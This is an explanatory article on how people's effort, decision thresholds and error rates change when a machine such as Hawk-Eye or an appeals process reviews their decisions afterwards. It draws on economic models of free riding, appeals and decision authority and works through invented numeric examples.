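# How human effort responds when automated review follows a human decision

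## What it means for a machine to check a decision after a person has made it

Automated review is a machine's check of a decision that a person has already made. The machine may flag, block or reverse the decision. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-documented case from professional tennis. From 2006, players at many tournaments on surfaces other than clay could challenge a line judge's call that a ball was in or out. The judge made the call without help from a machine. After a challenge, Hawk-Eye, a system of six to ten cameras that reconstructs the ball's path, displayed the landing point on a large screen in the stadium. If the judge had called the ball out and the display showed it touching the line, the call changed to "in".

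The line judge's call is the initial decision, which is the one a person makes before any automated review. The final decision is the one that stands after all stages of review. When nobody challenged the call, the two decisions were the same, even if the judge was wrong.

Line judges have since nearly disappeared from top-level tennis. The ATP Tour, the main men's circuit, switched to fully automated calls for the 2025 season, and the French Open is the only Grand Slam tournament that still employs line judges, according to SuperSport's *Roland Garros to keep line judges for 2026 tournament* (2025). Machines also check decisions after people make them in other kinds of work. Major League Baseball adopted a challenge system for ball and strike calls in 2026, and some companies use software to screen the price changes their staff make.

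A person who knows that a machine will check their decision may work differently from someone who expects no check. They may change their effort, meaning the attention, time or care they put into getting the initial decision right. They may also make different kinds of mistakes. An organisation may therefore misjudge the benefit of a checking machine if it bases its estimate on the mistakes people made before the machine was introduced.

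### Which of the two goes first

Most research on people and decision software studies machines that give advice before the person decides. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls this an AI-first workflow and contrasts it with a human-first workflow, in which the person commits to a provisional answer before seeing any recommendation. The human-first workflow overlaps with automated review when the check only warns, because the person can then revise the answer, which a binding check does not allow.

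Advice also differs from later review because it gives the person information about the case at hand. Line judges made each call without any information from Hawk-Eye about where that ball had landed, so Hawk-Eye could influence the call only through what they expected to happen next or had learned from earlier reversals.

Regulators usually have the reverse arrangement in mind, in which a person checks a machine. Faas and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, describe it as monitoring a running system for failures, unsafe behaviour or biased outcomes, and intervening where necessary, for instance by overwriting its decisions. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of every system it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), adding a human to the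 process does not by itself remove a system from that class.

The Act is less strict about software that checks a decision after a person has made it. *Recital 53*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists conditions under which a system in a sensitive area poses no significant risk. One condition covers software that detects deviations from a person's earlier pattern of decisions, such as a program that checks a teacher's grades afterwards and flags anomalies. The reasoning is that the software follows a completed human assessment and is not meant to replace or influence it without proper human review. A check that reverses decisions by itself would not meet this condition. The recital does not mention that even a check that only flags anomalies can affect later decisions, since a teacher who knows the program will run may grade the next essays differently.

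### Four features of a review system

Some review software examines every decision, while selective review checks only some, often those that an affected party challenges. Tennis players had two or three challenges per set and kept a challenge when it succeeded. Baseball teams start each game with two on similar terms, and only the batter, pitcher or catcher may use them, as Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*. What triggers a check matters because it limits the catch rate, written η, which is the share of initial mistakes that review corrects. Even with perfectly accurate cameras, the catch rate is low if players leave most mistakes unchallenged. In the tennis study, η therefore describes the whole procedure, including the players' judgement about when to challenge.

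An automated check can be binding or advisory. The baseball system's ruling is final once a player requests it, whereas the grading program only raises a flag, and a person decides. Some machine verdicts have no official force. At the 2026 French Open, João Fonseca kept a point after the chair umpire inspected the mark of his forehand and ruled the ball in, although electronic line-calling on television showed it out, according to Fox Sports' *French Open chief Mauresmo backs human judgment after Ruud line-call controversy*.

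Television viewers saw that disagreement, so an official can face public exposure even when review doesn't reverse the decision. A reversal can also happen without public exposure, as when software corrects an entry and only a supervisor sees the log. Who sees a reversal, and how soon, affects the penalty for being overruled, written r, which can be lost reputation, embarrassment or extra work. For an official, r is probably higher when the correction appears on a stadium screen in front of players and the crowd than when it appears as a line in a log.

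Systems also differ in what happens after a reversal. When Hawk-Eye showed during a rally that an "in" call was wrong, the point was over. A mistaken "out" call had already stopped play, and the players could not resume the rally. The chair umpire had to judge whether the call had hindered the player facing the shot, and then award the point or order a replay. The remedy cost, written k, is the loss the organisation still bears after review has corrected a mistake. It looks higher for the mistaken "out" call, and the additional ruling gave the players another decision to dispute.

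### Less effort, more effort, or different mistakes

A common worry is that people will take less care because the machine will catch some of their mistakes. Effort crowd-out is a fall in human effort caused by the presence of a machine's prediction or check.

Review can also motivate people to take more care, since a right decision avoids an unpleasant reversal. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a study of pairs of human inspectors, started from a related hypothesis that the first inspector would not reduce their effort, because the second could assess their work. Whether review increases or reduces effort depends on how much one more unit of effort is worth to the person, which a high η tends to lower and a high r tends to raise.

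The person may also lean towards the answer that is less likely to lead to a troublesome reversal, whether or not their effort changes. If overturned "out" calls lead to arguments and overturned "in" calls do not, a line judge in doubt has a reason to say "in".

The final error rate does not show whether people's own work improved, worsened or stayed the same after review was introduced. In an invented example, people make 10 mistakes per 100 decisions without review, and 7 mistakes remain with it. If the machine catches 30 per cent of mistakes, people are still making 10, and the machine accounts for the whole improvement. If it catches 50 per cent, people are making 14, so their own work has worsened, but the machine more than makes up for it. If it catches 12.5 per cent, people are making 8, and two thirds of the improvement comes from their own work. If the machine failed one day without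 warning, the final count would rise from 7 to 10, 14 or 8 respectively.

### Threshold and sharpness

Even the initial error rate can hide a change, because it combines two kinds of mistake. The figures below, also invented, describe a line judge who calls 100 balls that landed in and 100 that landed out.

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken "out" calls (100 balls that landed in) | 30 | 10 |
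| Mistaken "in" calls (100 balls that landed out) | 10 | 30 |

The judge makes 40 mistakes in each column, but the decision threshold has changed. This threshold is how strong the evidence must be before a person chooses one answer over the other. With review in place, the judge needs less evidence to call a ball in. The judge's sharpness, which is how well a person tells the two kinds of case apart wherever the threshold lies, has stayed the same.

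Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse decisions made on uncertain evidence, measures the two separately. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas. For the line judge, let H be the share of balls that landed in and drew an "in" call, and F the share of balls that landed out and drew an "in" call. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

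where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The quantity d′ measures sharpness. The quantity c measures the threshold, and a positive value means reluctance to call a ball in. From the left column of the table to the right, H goes from 0.70 to 0.90 and F from 0.10 to 0.30. Sharpness is 1.81 in both columns, while c moves from +0.38 to −0.38.

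Where the threshold ought to lie depends on how common each kind of case is and on what each mistake costs. If the value of a right call counts as part of the cost of a wrong one, the judge should say "in" when the evidence favours "in" over "out" by at least the ratio

$$\beta^* = \frac{\Pr(\text{out})}{\Pr(\text{in})} \times \frac{\text{cost of a mistaken "in" call}}{\text{cost of a mistaken "out" call}}$$

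If equal numbers of balls land in and out, the left column fits a judge for whom a mistaken "in" call is about twice as bad as a mistaken "out" call. The right column fits a judge for whom the reverse is true. A review system that makes one type of reversal more painful could cause this change without affecting the judge's eyesight or attention.

The total number of mistakes can stay the same even when attention has really fallen. Another judge might make 20 mistakes of each kind, again 40 in total, but with a d′ of only 1.68. This judge discriminates less well than the judge in the table but has a threshold that better limits the total, and the two differences cancel.

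Where researchers know exactly how far each ball or pitch was from the line, they can estimate the same two quantities in inches. Lee and colleagues model the probability that a baseball umpire calls a strike as

$$\Pr(\text{strike}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d+\alpha)/\sigma}}$$

where d is the pitch's distance inside a fixed reference edge of the strike zone. The parameter α locates the threshold: it is how far outside that edge the umpire is equally likely to call a ball or a strike. The parameter σ describes how gradually the calls change from one answer to the other. A pitch σ inches outside the even-odds point has about a 27 per cent chance of a strike call, and a pitch σ inches inside it about 73 per cent, so a smaller σ means a sharper umpire.

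### Why effort is hard to measure

These quantities are all substitutes for effort. Almog and colleagues state that their tennis records do not show effort directly, and other researchers face the same limitation.

The initial error rate is the most common substitute, but it is hard to obtain because official records tend to keep only the final decision. Lee and colleagues had to flip the recorded outcome of every overturned pitch to recover the umpire's original call, and the tennis researchers pieced the original calls together from ball locations, challenge records and video. Researchers also need to know the right answer for unreviewed decisions. Hawk-Eye logged ball locations whether or not a player challenged, with an average error that its makers put at 3.6 mm. Few workplaces have anything comparable. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, for example, nobody learns whether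 that person would have returned to court if released.

Even with good data, the error rate depends on the threshold and the difficulty of the cases as well as on effort. Sharpness separates out the threshold, but it also rises with skill. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports an experiment in which training in how to recognise AI-generated images raised participants' d′ by 0.36, while their threshold moved by a statistically insignificant 0.12. The participants could have become better at the task without trying harder. An official who learns from a season of public corrections could improve in the same way.

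Time spent and search behaviour seem to be closer measures of effort, but an experiment on circuit boards shows how both can mislead. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in*, asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 blurred images. Participants could see detail only inside a small square that they moved with the mouse, so the software recorded how much of each board they uncovered and how long they took. Half worked alone, and the others received boards on which a robot had apparently marked the defects. This order is the reverse of automated review, but it raises the same measurement problem. The robot's marks were correct for three quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects.

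The two groups uncovered similar shares of the images, took about the same time and rated their own effort similarly. But people working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five defects, while people working after the robot found 3.3. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the second group kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they uncovered. The size of the gap is uncertain, because each person had only five defects to find and the difference (Z = −1.83) is significant at the 5 per cent level only in a one-sided test. If they are right about the cause, people can pay less attention without it showing in the time they take, how much they search or the effort they report.

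Shorter decision times can also be misleading. Both groups began at about 19 seconds per image and ended at about 11, a drop the researchers attributed mostly to practice. A radiologist or umpire who speeds up after a review system arrives may have stopped taking care, or may have become better at the job.

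## The marginal value of effort when a later check may catch the mistake

A person who expects a check still has to weigh the trouble of getting a decision right against what a mistake would cost them. If the decision is wrong and the check misses it, they bear a loss w, which may be blame, lost pay or regret at the bad result. If the check catches it, they bear r, the cost of being overruled, instead. The check catches a share η of mistakes, so one initial mistake costs the person on average

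$$L = (1-\eta)w + \eta r$$

Let x be the person's effort and p(x) the probability that the initial decision is wrong, which falls as x rises. One more unit of effort is then worth

$$-p'(x)\,\times\,[(1-\eta)w + \eta r]$$

The marginal value of effort is the fall in the probability of a mistake from one more unit of effort, multiplied by the average loss from a mistake. The person keeps adding effort until the burden of the next unit exceeds its value.

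Without review, every mistake carries a loss of w. Review catches a mistake with probability η, and a caught mistake carries a loss of r instead, so review changes the expected loss from a mistake by η(r − w). It therefore lowers effort exactly when r is below w and raises effort when r is above w. The catch rate η affects the size of the change but not its direction.

Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, obtain the same expression for a trial judge whose verdicts an appeals court may reverse. Their w is the judge's concern about the harm from a wrong verdict, and their r is the damage to the judge's reputation. Other things equal, a judge who cares more about the harm works less once appeals exist, because the higher court repairs some of it, while a judge who cares more about reputation works harder. Feess and Sarel (2015),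 in *Judicial effort and the appeal system*, point out the awkward implication that courts should appoint judges who do not care about the result. They trace it to the assumptions that appeals courts never reverse a correct verdict and that an appeals court's accuracy does not depend on the trial judge's work.

Using case records from a German trial court, Berlemann and Christmann (2016) found in *Do Judges React to the Probability of Appellate Review?* that judges put in less effort when an appeal was unlikely, after allowing for the complexity of the case. This fits the judge who worries about reversal. If r had been below w, a lower chance of appeal should have led to more effort. But the reviewers were human judges, and a reversal by a senior colleague may hurt more than a correction by software.

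The calculation applies to each kind of mistake separately, so review can move the decision threshold as well as effort. Suppose a line judge loses 100 from either kind of uncorrected mistake, and a check catches 80 per cent of both. The judge loses 125 when an "out" call is reversed and 50 when an "in" call is reversed. The average loss is then 120 from a mistaken "out" call and 60 from a mistaken "in" call. If equal numbers of balls land in and out, the judge does best to call a ball out only when the evidence for "out" is more than twice as strong as the evidence for "in".

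### A worked example

In an invented example, a person who makes no effort gets 20% of decisions wrong, and full effort (x = 1) removes every mistake, so p(x) = 0.20(1 − x). Effort costs 20x², so each further step costs more than the last. An uncorrected mistake costs the person w = 100. If L is the person's expected loss from a mistake, the next unit of effort is worth 0.20L and costs 40x, so the person chooses x = L/200.

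| | Average cost of a mistake, L | Effort, x | Initial error rate | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| One check, η = 0.8, r = 0 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.180 | 0.036 |
| One check, η = 0.8, r = 125 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.080 | 0.016 |
| Two checks, each η = 0.8, r = 0 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.196 | 0.008 |

If effort had stayed at 0.5, a single check would have cut the final error rate from 0.10 to 0.02. With r = 0, the final rate falls only to 0.036, because the person puts in less effort and their own error rate rises from 0.10 to 0.18. With r = 125, the person works harder, and the final rate falls to 0.016, below the 0.02 expected with unchanged effort.

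When the catch rate is high, raising w, the penalty for final mistakes, increases L much less than raising r by the same amount. The organisation could raise L from 20 to 120 by setting r at 125. It would have to raise w from 100 to 600 to get the same result, because the person incurs w for only one initial mistake in five.

### When a weak check leaves more mistakes than no check

Review can also increase the number of final mistakes. If the cost of effort is lower, at about 11.1x², and everything else is as before, a person working without review chooses x = 0.9 and gets 2 decisions in 100 wrong. With a check that catches 20 per cent of mistakes and r = 0, effort falls to 0.72. The initial error rate rises from 0.020 to 0.056, and the final rate is about 0.045, more than twice the rate without review.

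Improving the automated review at first raises the final error rate further, to a peak of about 0.056 when it catches 44 per cent of mistakes. Review has to catch about 89 per cent of mistakes before the final error rate is lower than it would be with no review.

The person in this example was already avoiding nine tenths of the mistakes that effort could prevent. With so few left, even a modest loss of care multiplies the number of mistakes, and a weak check doesn't catch enough to make up for it. With these curves and r = 0, a check can increase final mistakes only if people were already avoiding more than half of the preventable ones. In the earlier example they were avoiding exactly half, and any catch rate above zero reduces the final error rate.

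Chopard, Fain and Roussey (2017) also warn that appeals can make court verdicts less accurate. One condition for this, in the published version of their paper, is that the judge cares more about errors than about reputation. In their model, more accurate courts also deter crime, which changes the mix of guilty and innocent defendants. The quality of checks on expense claims may well affect what employees submit, whereas the quality of line calls in tennis doesn't affect where the ball lands.

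### Saved effort as a gain

A fall in effort frees time and attention that the person can spend on something else. The table below uses the first example again and, for each decision, adds the cost of effort to the harm from uncorrected mistakes. It leaves out the cost of running the machine and the penalty r. The person's own w is 100 throughout.

| | Cost of effort | Total if an uncorrected mistake does harm of 100 | Total if it does harm of 1,000 |
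|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 5.0 | 15.0 | 105.0 |
| Review, effort held at 0.5 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 25.0 |
| Review, r = 0 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Review, r = 125 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 23.2 |

When the person's w covers all the harm, the arrangement with the least effort has the lowest total cost. Holding effort at 0.5 would prevent 1.6 more mistakes per 100 decisions, which would reduce the harm per decision by 1.6 but raise the cost of effort by 4.8. Even the weak check in the previous example lowers the total cost, from 11.0 to 10.2, although it more than doubles the number of mistakes.

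The ranking changes when most of the harm falls on other people. If an uncorrected mistake does harm of 1,000 and the person feels only a tenth of it, the fall in effort raises the total from 25.0 to 36.2. The weak check then raises its total from 29 to about 51. So effort crowd-out is a problem mainly when decision-makers bear little of the damage, or don't feel the remedy cost k that remains after a mistake is corrected.

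If r is a fine, somebody receives the money, but nobody gains if it is embarrassment. In that case, a high r adds an expected loss of 8 per decision, which brings the total in the last row to 16.8 when the harm is 100. That is more than the total without any review.

### Wrongful reversals

The examples so far assume that the machine never overturns a correct decision. Feess and Sarel illustrate the more general case with a phone that corrects spelling automatically. It fixes most typing errors, misses some and occasionally changes a correct word. Every correction makes a noise that the writer's boss can hear.

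Let φ be the share of correct initial decisions that review wrongly reverses. If the person is right with probability a, the final decision is right with probability

$$a(1-\varphi) + (1-a)\eta = \eta + (1-\varphi-\eta)\,a$$

More effort therefore improves final accuracy in proportion to 1 − φ − η. Suppose a machine is right 90 per cent of the time, and its decision doesn't depend on the person's and is always final. It corrects 90 per cent of the person's mistakes (φ = 0.9) and overturns 10 per cent of their correct decisions (η = 0.1), so 1 − φ − η is zero. The final decision is right 90 per cent of the time however hard the person works. Tennis line judges were in this position once a player had challenged a call, because Hawk-Eye's ruling did not depend on the judge's call. Their care could still affect the unchallenged calls and spare them a reversal.

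A wrongful reversal costs the person both w and r, since the result is wrong and the machine has overruled them. The average benefit of avoiding a mistake becomes

$$(1-\eta-\varphi)\,w + (\eta-\varphi)\,r$$

With η = 0.8 and φ = 0.05, review raises effort only if r exceeds 113, compared with 100 when φ is zero. In the worked example with r = 0, a φ of 0.05 raises the final error rate from 0.036 to 0.078. Nearly all of the increase comes from correct decisions that the machine changes to wrong ones.

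The two terms in this expression also appear in a model of pay in *Washed Out by the Crowd?* (Ye, 2026), in which later reviewers check an analyst's report and the employer cannot observe the analyst's effort. The employer can pay a bonus when the final decision proves correct or when it agrees with the analyst's report. Suppose effort makes the initial report 10 percentage points more likely to be right. With η = 0.8 and φ = 0.05, effort raises the chance of a correct final decision by only 1.5 points, but raises the chance of agreement by 7.5 points. A bonus for correctness would therefore have to be five times as large as a bonus for agreement to motivate the same effort.

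Ye shows that a bonus for agreement between the reviewer and the first report is better than a bonus based on the final result once review corrects at least half of all mistakes, provided both bonuses reward effort at all. If reviewers just copy the first report, they agree with it regardless of the effort behind it, whereas the final result fully reflects that effort.

Ye assumes that effort affects later stages only through whether the initial decision is right. Feess and Sarel drop this assumption, because a trial judge who establishes the facts carefully also helps the appeals court. They show that if effort improves the appeals court's accuracy at least as much as the judge's own, and doesn't change the chance of an appeal, all judges work at least as hard with appeals as without.

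One draft paper describes an experiment in which a computer acts as the appeals court, and each of its verdicts has a known probability of being correct. Students playing judges can pay 400 of their 1,200 currency units to raise the accuracy of their own verdict from 50 to 70 per cent. Half of the verdicts go to appeal. For one group, the appeal is right 70 per cent of the time whether or not the judge pays. For the other, its accuracy rises from 70 to 90 per cent if the judge pays.

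By these figures, paying would raise final accuracy from 50 to 70 per cent without appeals. It raises accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent in the first group and from 60 to 80 per cent in the second. The fixed-accuracy appeal therefore halves the gain from effort, while the appeal that improves with effort leaves the gain unchanged.

In a further condition, judges lose 500 units whenever the computer reverses them. Paying cuts the chance of a reversal by only 4 percentage points in the first group and 8 in the second, which saves 20 and 40 units on average. A large response to the fine would therefore suggest that people dislike reversal for its own sake. The published version, *Judicial Effort and the Appeals System* (Feess and Sarel, 2018), reports that effort increased when judges lost units for being reversed, and when the reviewer's accuracy rose with the judge's effort.

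Human care can help some automated reviewers but not others. A line judge's care did not help Hawk-Eye, but a program that reads a doctor's notes has more information when the notes are full.

### Several checks, and checks that fail on the same cases

When several checks follow one another, their effects on the value of effort multiply. If each check leaves effort with 20 per cent of its value, two leave it with 4 per cent. In the worked example, a second check with η = 0.8 and r = 0 cuts effort from 0.10 to 0.02. The final error rate is 0.008, twice the 0.004 it would have been if effort had stayed at 0.5. Ye proves that, in a chain of reviewers who each see only the previous decision and one new piece of evidence, the first person's effort eventually has almost no influence on the final result, provided the evidence can sometimes overturn the first report.

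The second check still helps in the example, but this isn't guaranteed. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that adding backup to a system that depends on people can make it less reliable, because each person leaves more of the work to the others.

The figure of 4 per cent also assumes that the second check catches 80 per cent of the mistakes the first missed. If both checks are AI models, their errors are unlikely to be independent enough for that. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. According to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), repeated judgements from one model are nearly identical, and the errors of different models are still substantially correlated.

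If the second check catches only 20 per cent of what the first one missed, the two together catch 84 per cent of mistakes, not 96. A person who believes the higher figure chooses x = 0.02, and the final error rate is 0.031, only a little lower than the 0.036 with one check alone.

The same problem can arise between the person and the machine. The catch rate measures how the machine performs on the cases the person gets wrong, which may be much harder than average. Suppose a machine catches 80 per cent of mistakes in a general test but only 50 per cent of this person's mistakes. If the person relies on the test result, they choose x = 0.10 and the final error rate is 0.090, barely below the 0.100 without review. If they know the true catch rate, they choose x = 0.25 and the final error rate is 0.075.

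A person and a machine may share fewer mistakes than two machines do. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compares people with four AI models at detecting synthetic images offered as legal evidence. Across 999 images, human correctness correlated with each model's at 0.26 to 0.34, while the models' correlations with each other were 0.66 to 0.84. For this task, a machine check probably adds more to a person's judgment than to another machine's. These figures come from one task, and people who know about the check may start to make different mistakes.

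Overlap also affects where effort is worthwhile. If a machine catches 95 per cent of careless slips but only 30 per cent of mistakes on difficult cases, then with w = 100 and r = 0, avoiding a slip is worth 5 to the person and avoiding a mistake on a difficult case is worth 70. The person gains by checking less for slips and spending more time on difficult cases, which may be what the organisation wants. The average catch rate would not show this difference.

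### Varian's model of free riding

Free riding means leaving a shared task to others who will do it anyway. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian (2004) analyses free riding among people whose efforts together determine whether a computer system works. He distinguishes three cases, using the defence of a city as an example. In the total-effort case, reliability depends on the sum of everyone's effort, as when all the builders work on one wall. In the weakest-link case, it depends on the smallest effort, because attackers will cross the wall at its lowest point. In the best-shot case, it depends on the largest effort, because there are several walls and only the highest matters.

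Each person compares the value they put on a working system with the cost of their effort. In the total-effort and best-shot cases, only the person with the highest ratio of value to cost does any work. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by doing more than the least motivated person, so that person determines the system's reliability.

A check that only corrects mistakes resembles the total-effort case, because a mistake survives only if both the person and the machine miss it. The match is exact if each unit of effort reduces a stage's failure rate by the same proportion. If efforts $x_1$ and $x_2$ give failure rates of $e^{-x_1}$ and $e^{-x_2}$, both stages fail with probability $e^{-(x_1+x_2)}$, which depends only on total effort. A check that can block work but not repair it is closer to the weakest-link case, because a good result requires the person to do good work and the machine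 to correctly pass it.

Varian then lets one person go first while the second watches and responds. Suppose that the failure rates are as above, effort costs 1 per unit, and the first person values a working system at 10 while the second values it at 8. Working alone, the first would reduce the failure rate to 0.10 and the second would reduce it to 0.125. The first person therefore does nothing, accepting the slightly higher failure rate to save all the effort. Varian concludes that, in the total-effort case, reliability is never higher when people act in sequence than when they act at the same time. If they do act in sequence, reliability is highest when the person with the lower ratio of value to cost goes first.

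This form of free riding works because the second person makes up for whatever the first leaves undone. Hawk-Eye could not compensate in this way, since it measured the ball equally well however careful the call had been. A person whose decisions are checked by such a machine can treat η as fixed, so the simple formula applies.

The free riding can still be complete. With the proportional failure rates and a constant cost of effort, a person with r = 0 works until the final error rate reaches the same level as without the machine, whatever the catch rate. If that level is 0.10 and the machine catches 80 per cent of mistakes, the person lets the initial error rate rise to 0.50. All of the benefit is then saved effort, until the machine is so good that the person stops trying. But in the worked example, the same catch rate cut final errors by almost two thirds. The two calculations differ only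 in how quickly effort reduces mistakes and how quickly it becomes costly. Theory alone does not settle either, so researchers have to measure the crowd-out in each setting.

Some AI reviewers respond to the quality of the work they check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which one AI model reviewed another's drafts. Each lookup counted as 3 minutes of the reviewer's time lost, and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it saved time on average only if the stated error rate was above 4.5 per cent. The reviewer checked more when the rate was higher. Almost every review covered either the whole draft or none of it, and the switch came near the break-even rate.

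If a person had written the drafts, such a reviewer would recreate Varian's problem, because a careful writer would lose the check and have to stay careful, while a careless one could keep relying on it.

Varian's remedy is to fine the person who could most easily have prevented the system's failure for the loss to others. With automated review, such a fine raises w, but a high catch rate weakens the fine's effect.

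### Shavell's model of appeals

Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, considers a different problem, in which the adjudicator knows the right decision but would prefer another, perhaps because of a personal view or a bribe. Either litigant can appeal at a cost, and the appeals court then imposes the right decision. Suppose that the right award is 100, an appeal costs each side 10 and the adjudicator would like to award 60. The claimant would appeal any award below 90, so the adjudicator awards 90. The threat of appeal raises the award by 30 even though nobody appeals, and the size of r makes no difference.

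When adjudicators can't tell which litigants would appeal, some appeals take place, and a higher r then brings decisions closer to the right one. These appeals also cost money, possibly more than they are worth.

Shavell's result, in which no appeals occur, doesn't carry over to honest mistakes. A line judge who calls a ball wrongly usually believes the call, and so can't keep errors within a range that nobody would challenge. Shavell's model describes deliberate deviation better than lack of care. It would fit a manager who wants to charge more than company policy allows and sets a price just below the level that the software flags.

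Shavell also compares appeals with random monitoring, in which a supervisor checks some decisions whether or not anyone complains. Monitoring works only if checks take place, and each check costs money. Litigants know a good deal about their own case and complain only when the decision is bad enough. Automation weakens this argument for selective review, because software can often check every decision at little extra cost. A later paper, *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010), argues that appeals are not worth using when the chance of success is below a threshold, and a cheaper check would lower that threshold. Complaints remain useful where the affected person has information that the software lacks.

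Relying on complaints can also distort decisions. Shavell finds that when only one side can appeal, as when someone claims a state benefit, the threat of appeal restrains only decisions against that side. Software that checked refused claims but not approved ones would likewise leave approvals unrestrained. Hübert (2019), in *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges*, shows that a judge with no personal bias may favour the litigant with more resources if the judge dislikes reversal enough.

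Some people may even want their decisions reviewed. In the *Careerist Judges* model, an appeal reveals information about a judge's ability that might otherwise stay hidden, and Shavell notes that talented judges may provoke appeals for this reason. An official may likewise gain some credit when a stadium screen confirms a call, which would make effort more valuable.

In Shavell's model with several levels of appeal, each court anticipates how the court above it would rule. The highest court's preferences therefore influence even the first adjudicator, whose decision can differ from the right one by at most the sum of the appeal costs at all levels. An automated stage breaks this chain of anticipation, because a camera system does not adjust its measurements to avoid a later reversal.

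*Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (1996) defends another of Shavell's assumptions, that appeals judges infer nothing from the mere fact that somebody appealed. Cameras meet this assumption better than courts do, since Hawk-Eye's measurement was the same whether or not a player had complained. But an AI model that receives a complaint along with the case might be more likely to find a mistake.

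Shavell's basic model also assumes that the reviewer reaches the right decision and that everyone can predict it. He finds that when the appeals court's decision is uncertain, adjudicators move towards the ruling they expect from it. A high r gives people the same reason to aim for the answer they expect from a machine, even if they think it is wrong. This would have mattered little with Hawk-Eye, because its average error was a few millimetres. It would matter more with software that checks whether a report is complete but not whether it is true.

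## Who should go last: models and experiments on the order of steps

An organisation that uses both a person and a machine to make a decision can arrange them in several ways. The machine can check the person's decision, the person can check the machine's, the two can work without seeing each other's answers, or the machine can sort the cases and pass only some of them to the person. The order affects what the person knows before choosing how much effort to make, and when that effort can still change the final decision.

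| Arrangement | What the person knows when choosing effort | When effort can change the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Person, then machine | The evidence in the case, and that a check may follow | When review would let the person's mistake stand |
| Machine, then person | The evidence and the machine's answer | When the machine is wrong, or the person might wrongly overrule it |
| Both, blind to each other | The evidence, and that a machine is judging the same case | When the rule for combining the answers gives the person's some weight |
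| Machine sorts first | The evidence, and that the machine passed the case on | In every case the person receives |

Blind working is much like automated review for the person, who decides without seeing the machine's answer in both cases. Suppose a machine gets 10 per cent of yes-or-no cases wrong, independently of the person, and a referee correctly settles every disagreement. The final decision is wrong only when both the person and the machine are wrong. If more care cuts the person's error rate from 20 to 10 per cent, the final error rate falls from 2 to 1 per cent. Automated review with η = 0.9 and no wrongful reversals gives the same figures. When the machine sorts first, the same improvement lowers the final error rate by 10 percentage points on the cases the person receives, because nobody checks those decisions afterwards.

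### Authority and initiative

Economists studied a similar problem between bosses and subordinates before they studied it with AI. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a subordinate investigates several projects and proposes one. The boss can overrule the proposal but has reason to do so only after learning enough to choose better. A boss who has learned nothing approves whatever the subordinate suggests, so the subordinate has real authority without formal authority.

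Let E be the probability that the boss learns what the projects are worth, b the value to the subordinate of their own favourite project, and g(e) the cost of effort e. The subordinate works until

$$(1-E)\,b = g'(e)$$

A better-informed boss therefore gets less initiative from subordinates. Giving a subordinate the formal right to decide restores some of that initiative, but the organisation then takes on some projects the boss would have rejected.

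This seems to contradict the common view that people behave better when somebody checks on them. Aghion and Tirole explain that the effect of checking depends on the task. More checking improves behaviour when everyone knows in advance which action is wrong, as with cheating on taxes. But when the job is to find the best option, a boss who already knows the answer makes the subordinate's search less useful. Line calling has elements of both, because the judge has to find the answer but a reversal also exposes a mistake.

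One variation of the model resembles automated review. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the boss evaluates the project afterwards and can stop it at a cost. The boss steps in only when the gain exceeds that cost, so the subordinate keeps more initiative than if every project needed approval. By the same reasoning, a high remedy cost k could protect effort, provided the organisation leaves small mistakes uncorrected.

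Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, replace the boss's investigation with an AI. With probability E, the AI discovers the value of every project at no cost, and otherwise it discovers nothing. In the basic version it never recommends the wrong project. The organisation's favourite project is worth B to the organisation and βb to the person. The person's favourite is worth b to the person and αB to the organisation. Both α and β lie between 0 and 1, and higher values mean the two sides' interests are closer. The person knows E but chooses how much effort to make before learning what the AI has found, and is not paid for results.

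If the AI has the final say, the person's effort satisfies the same equation as in Aghion and Tirole's model. If the person has the final say, it satisfies

$$(1-E\beta)\,b = g'(e)$$

Since β is at most 1, people work at least as hard when they are in charge. With the AI in charge, effort matters only when the AI finds nothing, so effort has the same value as under automated review with a catch rate of E and no penalty for being overruled. Neither model includes such a penalty, which could offset or even reverse the loss of effort.

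In an invented example, effort costs e²/2, α is 0.9, β is 0.2 and the AI finds the answer half the time. The table gives the organisation's average gain as a share of B.

| | No AI | AI has the final say | Person has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated person (b = 1) | 0.900 | 0.725 | 0.860 |
| Less motivated person (b = 0.5) | 0.450 | 0.613 | 0.680 |

In both rows, the organisation does better with the person in charge, even though the AI picks the better project whenever it finds one. When the person is motivated, the organisation does best without AI.

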